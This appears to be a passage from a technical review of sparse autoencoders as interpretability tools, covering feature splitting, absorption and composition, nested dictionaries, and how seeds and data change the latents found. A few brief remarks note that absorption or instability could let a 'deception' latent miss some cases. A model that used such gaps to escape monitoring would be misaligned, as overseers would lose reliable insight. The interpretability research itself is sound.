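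In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but doesn't fire on some of the cases that fit it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a new latent for that name fired instead.

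In feature composition, one latent stands for a combination of concepts that can occur separately, such as "blue square". Neither concept includes the other, whereas in the other two effects one does, as "punctuation mark" includes "comma".

### The latent that missed "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied absorption using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. They trained linear probes to read the first letter from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and looked for latents that also detected it. In one dictionary they found two latents for L, one for capitals and one for lower case. They considered this kind of splitting fairly harmless because both latents were easy to find.

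Another dictionary had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's "S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Setting this latent to zero damaged the model's answer far more than zeroing any other, but had little effect once the researchers had removed the "S" component from its direction. The "short" latent therefore carried the spelling information, which an analyst could not learn from its obvious label, "short".

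Absorption makes the code cheaper. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. Separate latents need a total strength of 2. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the "short" latent takes over a share δ of the "S" direction, and the general latent fires less strongly by the same amount when the word is "short". The activation is still rebuilt perfectly, while the average total strength is

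$$p_{both}(2-\delta) + p_{S\ only}$$

where $p_{both}$ is the proportion of inputs with both concepts and $p_{S\ only}$ is the proportion with just the general one. The cost falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1, at which point the general latent is silent on "short". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that the proof compares only one family of dictionaries, in which directions can change length, so it doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs. Fixing the lengths wouldn't remove the incentive in this example, though. A direction of length 1 halfway between the two concepts could rebuild "short" at strength √2, about 1.41, which is still less than 2.

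Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or where the general latent still fires weakly. Absorption is a serious problem for monitoring because a latent labelled "deception" could fire on every example an analyst checks, but not fire on some kind of deception for which the dictionary has a more specific latent.

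*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives both splitting and absorption from the standard L1 objective. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another one does, so a latent for "labrador" can't coexist with one that fires on all dogs. The dictionary can avoid this conflict by splitting, which gives each breed its own latent, or by absorption, which restricts the "dog" latent to other breeds. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting. In an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents and found none that broke the condition. If an SAE has no general "dog" latent, that is poor evidence that the network has no general concept of a dog, since the training objective would tend to remove such a latent anyway.

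Dorrell's analysis also gives a reason to doubt that an unlimited dictionary would reveal the true features. Gao and colleagues warned about a dictionary with a separate entry for each activation. With enough latents, this dictionary is an optimal solution under the L1 objective, because a single latent pointing at an activation needs less total strength than two latents added together. Real dictionaries are far from this limit, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) report in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that broad latents lost to splitting can return in very large dictionaries.

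### Blue squares

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates composition with a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so it represents a blue square with two active latents. A larger dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, and needs only one active latent for a blue square.

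Suppose the six concepts are perpendicular directions of length 1. Rebuilding a blue square takes a total strength of 2 with the dictionary of six and √2 with the dictionary of nine, so the L1 penalty favours the nine, as it favoured the single latent for French contracts. If a TopK rule allows only one active latent, the dictionary of six must leave out either "blue" or "square", for a squared error of 1, while the dictionary of nine has no error. The smaller dictionary finds the simple concepts because it has too few latents for the nine combinations.

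The combined latents reconstruct the input less accurately if colour and shape vary in strength independently. If "blue" has strength 1 and "square" has strength 0.5, the "blue square" latent's best reconstruction gives both a strength of 0.75, with a squared error of 0.125. A dictionary of combinations would need more latents to cover different proportions. Training should therefore favour combined latents most where two concepts usually occur in a fixed ratio.

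People disagree about whether learning combinations of features is a mistake. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested the idea that the sparsity penalty leads SAEs to learn common combinations instead of the "true" features in the data. A reader replied that one of the results looked like a success for the SAE. Evan Anders answered that it had seemed a failure on the assumption that an SAE should recover the known underlying features. The experimenter chooses these features in a toy model, but nobody has a list of them for a language model. Even a list of the concepts that generated the data wouldn't settle the question, because a network might itself store "blue square" as one unit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a dictionary can differ from the list of generating concepts and still describe the model correctly.

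Small dictionaries also distort concepts, through what is called hedging: one latent merges several concepts because the dictionary has too few latents to represent them separately. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, Peng and colleagues found one that fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the *Transformers* films. Their dictionary of 131,072 had separate latents for these.

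### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether any size of SAE finds what they call canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete (nothing missing) and atomic (no smaller parts). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the size each time from 768 latents to 98,304. Reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44.

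To compare the dictionaries, Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching. Because the decoder only adds up directions, researchers can insert a latent from one SAE into another. If a latent from a larger SAE reduces the smaller one's error, it supplies information that the smaller one lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it has to *replace* its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

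Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel, and adding such latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. Leask and colleagues call the smaller dictionary incomplete because it lacks latents like this one.

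Adding a larger SAE's novel latents to a smaller SAE, and then swapping in its reconstruction latents, turned the smaller SAE into the larger one. Repeating this in stages took an SAE from 768 latents to 12,288, and each step improved the reconstruction on average. Swapping also reduced the number of active latents, because the larger SAE expressed similar information more sparsely. Some swaps replaced one broad latent with several narrow ones, as splitting would suggest. But some latents in the larger SAE closely matched several latents in the smaller one. A latent for "blue square", for example, would match both "blue" and "square".

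The 0.7 threshold is a rough guide. A latent that combines two perpendicular concepts equally has a similarity of about 0.71 with each, so it barely counts as a reconstruction latent. One that combines three has a similarity of 0.58 with each and would count as novel, even if the smaller dictionary already had all three. The researchers found that latents below the threshold tended to reduce the error, so most of those latents probably are novel, but the exact number depends on the threshold. They set it at 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

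Peng and colleagues used the same threshold to argue that much of a dictionary persists as it grows. They trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. A match in direction alone could be misleading, since "blue" would match "blue square", but they also compared when latents fired, again requiring a correlation of 0.7. By this test, 60 percent of latents persisted in one model and 66 percent in the other. If all nine coloured shapes were equally common, the firing of "blue" and "blue square" would have a correlation of only 0.5, so this test would not match them. A good part of a small dictionary seems to keep its meaning as the dictionary grows, at least in these models.

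### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents in large dictionaries have smaller parts by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. It used about four of its 2,304 meta-latents to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

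The researchers gave a language model the descriptions of the meta-latents active for a given latent and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It was right in 73 percent of 1,000 trials, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing their directions with the closest ones from such an SAE made the reconstruction only slightly worse. So concepts in the large dictionary could be described, at least partly, as combinations of concepts from a small one.

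Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the latents of large ones are often not atomic. Enlarging a dictionary fixes the first problem by adding novel latents but worsens the second by adding compound latents. The researchers therefore doubt that any single size gives a complete list of atomic concepts. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from two fairly small language models and includes no very large SAEs.

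The evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence for compounds. A blue square is just something blue and square, but someone can be a famous German scientist whose name starts with E without being Einstein. The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and whatever makes Einstein different from other German scientists may lie in the remaining 45 percent. Some of the parts also look more like associations. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, but a Californian city isn't part of the concept of Android. The meta-SAE shows that latents have a lot in common, but not that they are only the sum of what they share.

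### Nested dictionaries

If these distortions come from the training objective, a different objective might remove them. Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, which train dictionaries of several sizes at once. Their main version has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 must rebuild the activation on their own, as must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally the whole dictionary. Training minimises the sum of the five errors:

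$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. (The full loss has a further term, which helps to prevent dead latents.) If a latent for female names is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "Lily" isn't, the general latent can't go silent on "Lily" without making the smallest dictionary's reconstruction worse.

Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary ones that used the same average number of active latents. The first three rows below are for dictionaries of 65,536 latents, and the last is for dictionaries of 36,864.

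| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Variance in latent directions that a meta-SAE explains | 55% | 42% |

The method nearly eliminates absorption on this task, but reconstruction is slightly worse and training takes about 50 percent longer. The last row, the researchers' indirect measure of composition, falls by only about a quarter. This is understandable, because nesting protects a concept only if the concept is useful enough to be included in one of the smaller dictionaries. Another proposal, *MetaSAEs* (2026), addresses composition more directly by penalising latents that a small second dictionary can easily rebuild.

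A researcher who nests dictionaries still has to choose a size for each one. When Bussmann and colleagues used three nested dictionaries instead of five, absorption increased. With ten, it decreased slightly, but the latents became harder for a language model to explain. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will appear across training runs or levels of sparsity.

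### Rival manuals or levels of detail

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. When they used single latents to classify texts, the best size varied between datasets. This advice is easy to accept if a larger dictionary only describes the same thing in more detail, as a street map shows a city in more detail than a map of the country does.

Splitting fits that picture well. If a large dictionary has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, an analyst can recover the small dictionary's "punctuation" latent with a simple rule: it fires whenever any of these does. The small dictionary is then a summary of the large one, and both can be correct. Absorption needs more care, because the label "starts with S" is false of a latent that doesn't fire on "short". But once the analyst knows which latents fire on the exceptions instead, the same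 kind of rule can recover "starts with S".

Composition doesn't fit, because neither dictionary of coloured shapes summarises the other. We can define "blue" as "blue circle, blue square or blue triangle", or define "blue square" as "blue and square". The basic concepts in one dictionary are derived in the other. This is closer to Quine's rival manuals, in which different ways of dividing a sentence compensate for different rules of combination. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, as long as all nine combinations occur and their strengths don't vary.

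The two dictionaries differ on combinations that the training data lacked. If the data had no green triangles, the dictionary of combinations would have only eight latents and could not reconstruct a green triangle well. The dictionary of six would combine "green" and "triangle". If the network also handles its first green triangle correctly, that would suggest that it uses colour and shape as reusable parts, as Evans's test of the stroke victim was meant to show for speakers. Whether the network composes concepts in this way is therefore a real question that experiments can address.

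Composition also makes it harder to work back from narrow latents to broad concepts. The latents for commas and full stops have an obvious common concept, but the nine coloured shapes can be grouped by colour or by shape. Suppose a large dictionary has four latents: "a customer's approval", "a customer's benefit", "a teacher's approval" and "a teacher's benefit". One analyst might group them by person and report that the model distinguishes customers from teachers, while another might group them by what the person gets and report that it distinguishes approval from benefit. Only the second grouping gives a candidate for a goal concept, but the list of latents gives no reason to prefer it.

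## How random seeds, data and training settings change the concepts found

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same activations in the same order, learn different latents if they start from different random weights. This is more surprising than a difference between SAEs of different sizes, since a larger dictionary has room for more latents. The starting weights depend on the random seed, a number that has nothing to do with the network under study. Two SAEs that differ only in their seed are the closest parallel in interpretability to Quine's two linguists.

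### Finding the same latent twice

The latents of a dictionary come in no particular order, so latent 12 in one SAE needn't correspond to latent 12 in another. To compare two dictionaries, researchers first have to match their latents, usually by cosine similarity.

The simplest rule pairs each latent with the closest one in the other dictionary, but then several latents can have the same partner. Suppose latents A1 and A2 have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with B1, and of 0.6 and 0.1 with B2. Both are closest to B1. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.4, while the other one-to-one pairing totals 1.0. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two rules matched almost the same latents in real dictionaries, with an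 overlap of 98 percent.

The definition of a match matters more. A latent has an encoder pattern, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder patterns and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Several later studies compare only decoder directions.

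A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees. Chance alone does not produce it. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rotated one dictionary at random, which kept the arrangement of its latents but removed any connection with the other dictionary. No pair then reached 0.7. But latents that match in direction can still differ in meaning, as latents for "blue" and "blue square" would.

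An experiment in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) shows how much the measure matters. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs from three seeds on images of handwritten digits. The average similarity between a latent and its closest counterpart was 0.48. In the same SAEs, 48 percent of latents had a counterpart by the decoder test, but only 1.7 percent did by Paulo and Belrose's stricter test. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds, but such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers counted.

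### How much two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose first compared two SAEs of 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents. SAEs of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, a model about fifty times larger, shared 30 percent. Most latents were either close to their counterparts or paired with something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose call latents with unrelated counterparts orphans. One orphan fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its best available match, with a similarity of 0.10, fired on small groups of characters inside longer words.

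Training more SAEs only slowly reduces the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that new runs would keep producing latents that no earlier run had found.

Gerasimov and colleagues used many more seeds, training 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. They gave each latent a reappearance rate, the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average rate was about 0.75. About half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

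Three quarters is much higher than 30 or 42 percent, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder patterns, which made their test easier to pass. Their dictionary was also smaller. Peng and colleagues found that agreement between seeds fell from 92 percent with 512 latents to 87 percent with 4,096 and 55 percent with 32,768, although the largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents.

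But size can't fully explain the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs of 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, the same size and model that gave Paulo and Belrose 42 percent, and in one layer 57 percent of the latents reappeared in nearly every run. Training time can't explain the gap either, because Paulo and Belrose trained for about eight times as long, and longer training raised agreement in their experiments. The most likely remaining causes are the encoder test and the choice of activations. Paulo and Belrose used the output of a layer's feed-forward part, while Gerasimov and colleagues used the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to.

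A larger dictionary can increase or reduce agreement. When the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 22 to 9 percent in one layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6 to 47 percent in one layer of Pythia.

Results also differ on which kind of SAE is more repeatable. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement among ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than among TopK SAEs, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. But in *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) measured an average similarity on Pythia 160M of 0.82 for TopK SAEs and only 0.47 for L1 SAEs.

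This is partly because the average covers the whole dictionary, including latents that hardly ever fire. The L1 dictionary had many of these, which lowered its score. Even in the TopK dictionary, pairs that fired fewer than three times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the pairs that fired most. Song and colleagues also picked the settings that gave each kind of SAE its highest agreement, so 0.82 is closer to a best case than to a typical result. The dependence on frequency is awkward for safety research because a latent for some unusual kind of deception would probably fire very rarely in ordinary text.

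The number of active latents, *k*, also affects stability. In the GPT-2 experiments, raising *k* from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5 to 12 percent. Lim and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia 70M with three seeds and found that 64 percent of latents were stable at *k* = 64 and 56 percent at *k* = 128, but only 3 percent at *k* = 256. More than two thirds of the latents were dead at *k* = 256, but even among the live ones, only about 16 percent were stable.

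### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this by switching latents off and feeding the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. Stable latents fire more than twice as often as unstable ones, so the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fairer. Removing the unstable latents made little difference to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable ones did much more damage to both.

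Stable and unstable latents also tend to get different labels. When a language model described what made each latent fire, it used the word "substring" for 39 percent of unstable latents and 11 percent of stable ones. It used "phrase" for 4 percent of unstable latents and 32 percent of stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words that begin with "wr", and a typical stable one fires on reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". Much of the difference between seeds is therefore in how spellings are divided up, although the orphan for Supreme Court citations shows that more meaningful latents can also lack a match in another seed.

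An unstable latent rarely reappears in other runs, but the region of activation space it belongs to does. Gerasimov and colleagues took the unstable latents from one run and found the main directions along which they varied. These directions accounted for the unstable latents of other runs almost as well. Different runs often seem to cover the same region with different sets of directions.

For example, suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and an SAE has three latents to cover it. One run might learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every direction in one dictionary is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, a cosine similarity of at most 0.5, so no latents match. Yet both dictionaries can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active latents. For a point at 30 degrees, both use latents with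 strengths of about 1.15 and 0.58. If the points are evenly spread around the circle, the two dictionaries have the same average reconstruction error, number of active latents and total latent strength.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related case with artificial data. They chose 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, 80 spread through the space and 20 confined to a single plane, and added eight of them together to make each activation. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions less well.

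This pattern looks like the one on the circle, where nothing favours one set of directions over the other. But in the artificial data, 20 definite directions generated the activations, and the SAEs failed to find them. A follower of Quine therefore can't infer from unstable latents in a stable region that there is no fact about which directions are correct.

The artificial case is also more extreme than GPT-2. By one measure of effective dimension, GPT-2's unstable latents occupy about 450 to 500 of the 768 available dimensions. That is fewer than the roughly 620 occupied by an equal number of stable latents, but far more than the two dimensions of a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that the mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

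Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability that researchers could measure in a single training run. The best was what they call neighbour crowding, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Crowded latents were more likely to reappear under other seeds. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every seed must find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave more freedom. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one is more crowded about 82 percent of the time. Choosing by firing frequency is right only 61 percent of the time.

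A latent in a crowded region can be matched to a similar direction in another dictionary that isn't its true counterpart, so Lim and colleagues checked the matches by comparing when the latents fired. The typical correlation between a stable latent and its match was 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of almost zero. The matches therefore seem to be real, and crowding is not simply a sign of arbitrary choices. One explanation Lim and colleagues suggest is that crowded regions contain important concepts that every run has to devote latents to.

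Two latents that fire on the same tokens may still affect the network differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether matched latents have the same effect by removing them and comparing the results. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

All these figures for language models may somewhat overstate the agreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same data in the same order for every seed, which probably makes the resulting dictionaries easier to match.

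### More data and different data

Changing the training data can also change the dictionary. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained SAEs on image models. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, agreement between seeds, measured by average similarity, was only about 0.54. They saw a similar loss of agreement when they altered 5 or 10 percent of the data.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with 5 million and closer still with 25 million. The latents took much longer to settle. These are the results for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, where BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the *average* number of active latents:

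| Training activations | Strict matches, BatchTopK | Same partner, BatchTopK | Strict matches, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 67% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 80% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 83% | 47% |

The strict matches pass Paulo and Belrose's test. The "same partner" column drops the 0.7 threshold and counts a latent whenever its encoder and decoder both match it to the same latent in the reference SAE. The dictionaries look fairly similar from the start by this standard, but it is weak. For example, the encoder and decoder both matched one latent for medical topics to a partner that fired on mathematical expressions and code.

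We can't tell from these percentages how close the SAEs came to the best possible agreement, because the comparison uses a single reference. Two SAEs each trained on 500 million activations might also disagree about many latents. The runs may also have started from the same random weights, since two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same position in both dictionaries. If so, runs with different seeds would probably have agreed even less.

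Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to whether the latents have settled. A laboratory that stopped training once the error levelled off could publish a list of concepts that would look quite different after ten times as much data. More data is not guaranteed to fix this. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents if, among other conditions, training finds the best solution and that solution is unique.

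The choice of activations also affects the latents. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples whose activations were chosen to be as far apart as possible. The spread-out samples contained larger activations (29 percent larger on average in the smallest sample). They often led to latents that a language model could describe more accurately, but random samples gave better reconstructions.

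### Making dictionaries agree

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement and use it to choose their settings. In artificial data with eight active features per input, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions best when *k* was also eight. Setting *k* too low was worse than setting it too high, because the SAE then had to merge features or leave some out. Nobody knows the right *k* for a language model, so they propose training several SAEs with different seeds at each setting and looking for the setting where the SAEs agree most.

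Fel and colleagues changed the SAE itself. In their archetypal SAE, each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, and a relaxed version allows small departures from this. In practice, they build the directions from 32,000 typical activations that summarise the data. On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised average similarity between seeds from 0.54 to 0.93. It explained 89.3 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.5 percent for TopK.

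Some of this improvement comes from the design. In the published pseudocode, the typical activations stay fixed during training and the weights start from a set pattern instead of random values, so different runs begin in much the same place, like two linguists who start with the same phrasebook. The directions also lie closer together than in a TopK dictionary, which makes high similarities easier to obtain. The archetypal SAEs also detected objects more accurately. When Fel and colleagues made collages of known objects, these SAEs could detect each object from a single latent with about 95 percent accuracy, compared with 81 to 83 percent for TopK. The method may not work as well for language, since Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions with it on text.

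Jedryszek and Crook tried a simpler method, penalizing large weights in the SAE. On Pythia 70M, the penalty raised the share of live latents that passed the strict test from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. It also killed about 90 percent of the 16,384 latents, leaving about 1,700. They suspect that most of the benefit came from reducing the dictionary to a suitable size, but they did not test whether an ordinary SAE of that size would do as well.

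### Good manuals and poor ones

SAEs that differ only in their seeds may not satisfy the premise of equal fit, because each leaves part of the activation unexplained. However, *PhysSAE* (2026), which examines networks trained to solve physics equations, reports an average similarity of only about 0.35 between seeds and describes the results as "different but equally valid decompositions".

The main TopK SAEs on GPT-2 explained 89 percent of the variance, leaving 11 percent unexplained. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical error is the square root of 0.11, about a third of an activation's typical distance from the average. If two SAEs made unrelated errors of this size, their reconstructions would typically differ by almost half that distance. Two SAEs with the same score can therefore reconstruct noticeably different vectors, and they may disagree only because both are incomplete.

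Several results suggest that much of the disagreement comes from imperfect dictionaries. Longer training raises agreement. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the encoder, which estimates a code (the strength of each concept) in a single step. If the estimate is poor, training adjusts the dictionary to fit the wrong strengths. Solving for each code separately during training increased agreement between seeds on both language and image models, and recovered the true directions almost perfectly in artificial data.

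Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often across many runs, then trained it briefly. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. At least some of the arbitrary choices in an ordinary run are therefore unnecessary for explaining that much variance.

Imperfect training doesn't explain everything. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent. And if poor fit were the only cause, SAEs that fitted better should agree more. Their comparison of different kinds of SAE shows no such pattern:

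| SAE on GPT-2 | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

Among the TopK SAEs, those with better reconstruction show less agreement. This makes sense because more active latents allow a closer reconstruction but also more ways to build the same vector. The trade-off isn't fixed, since JumpReLU (last row) matches the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable latents, though it uses more active latents.

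Good SAEs can also disagree because they have more latents than they need. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data made from 80 features. The best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but two such SAEs had an average similarity of only 0.77 with each other. The SAEs had all found nearly all the features and differed mostly in their surplus latents. When the SAEs had only 80 latents for 800 features, they were too small, and similarity fell to 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between SAEs. Song and colleagues think that SAEs on language models usually have too few latents overall, but may still have surplus latents for the most common concepts.

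The premise of equal fit therefore holds for much less of a dictionary than the 30 percent figure for shared latents suggests. Common latents mostly reappear when the SAE is well trained with suitable settings. Many of the others differ because of short training, poor codes or a badly chosen size, which researchers can correct. The 8 percent that remain unstable after long training are a better candidate for a genuine tie of the kind the circle illustrates. But those SAEs still leave about a tenth of the variance unexplained, and a dictionary that explained the rest with equally sparse codes might resolve the remaining differences or add new ones.

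## When two dictionaries conflict and when they say the same thing

Two SAEs can share fewer than half of their latents without supporting conflicting claims about the network. Whether they conflict depends on how the unmatched latents are related, which match rates don't measure because they only count pairs of similar latents.

### Five relations and their tests

The simplest difference between two dictionaries is that they list the same latents in a different order. A latent may also have a longer direction in one dictionary and a correspondingly smaller strength. An analyst can test for this by looking for a one-to-one pairing of latents that makes the two codes agree on every input, apart from a constant factor for each latent.

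One dictionary may also divide the same material more finely than the other, as in feature splitting. An analyst can test for this by checking whether a fixed rule recovers each broad latent from the narrow ones, including on inputs not used to find the rule. The rule doesn't work in reverse, since we can't infer which punctuation mark a token is just from knowing that it is punctuation.

The dictionaries may also be partial lists that complement each other, like one phrasebook for restaurants and another for railway stations. The stitching method of Leask and colleagues can test for this, as long as the analyst checks that each dictionary has latents that improve the other. Checking only one direction isn't enough, because a large dictionary may contain everything in a small one.

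A group of latents in one dictionary may span the same subspace as a group in the other but along different axes, so individual latents need not have counterparts. To test for this, the analyst projects each direction in one group onto the subspace spanned by the other group, checks for a remainder, and then repeats the test with the groups swapped. If there is no remainder either way, the analyst still has to check whether a fixed rule converts each group's code into the other's. The repeatable regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found beneath unstable latents suggest a relation of this kind.

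Finally, the dictionaries may really conflict, in that they lead analysts to predict different results for the same experiment. The test is to write down both predictions and run the experiment.

Two dictionaries can be related in several of these ways at once, with reordered latents in one region and different axes in another.

### A compass with two sets of axes

Suppose a model reading a story tracks which way a character is facing. It represents this as a point on a circle of radius 1 in a plane, with east at (1, 0) and north at (0, 1). One SAE has learned four directions, which an analyst labels "east", "north", "west" and "south". Another SAE has learned the same four directions turned by 45 degrees, labelled "north-east", "north-west", "south-west" and "south-east". Each SAE needs two opposite directions along each of its two axes because strengths can't be negative.

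The strength of each latent is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the point, or zero if the cosine is negative.

| Character faces | Code with the first dictionary | Code with the turned dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| East (0°) | east 1 | north-east 0.707, south-east 0.707 |
| 30° north of east | east 0.866, north 0.5 | north-east 0.966, south-east 0.259 |
| North-east (45°) | east 0.707, north 0.707 | north-east 1 |

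Both dictionaries rebuild every point exactly, with at most two active latents. If characters face every direction equally often, the average total strength of the latents is also the same, 4/π or about 1.27. The two dictionaries therefore tie on reconstruction error, the number of active latents and the L1 penalty.

Yet the dictionaries seem to support different discoveries. With the first, north-east is an equal mix of two concepts, and an analyst might report that the model builds it out of north and east. With the turned dictionary, north-east is a single concept, and it is north that looks like a compound. But a fixed rule gives the strength of the "north-east" latent from the first dictionary's code:

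$$z_{NE} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{(z_E - z_W) + (z_N - z_S)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Similar rules give the other three strengths, and other rules convert them back to the original code. An analyst can work out the same things about the character from either code. The codes differ only in notation, unless the analyst also claims that the model itself builds north-east from two parts.

Matching latents by direction captures this relation poorly. Each latent has a similarity of 0.707 with two latents in the other dictionary, just above the usual threshold of 0.7, so every latent counts as matched. The two dictionaries for the time of day, with three directions each, were related in the same way but had no matches.

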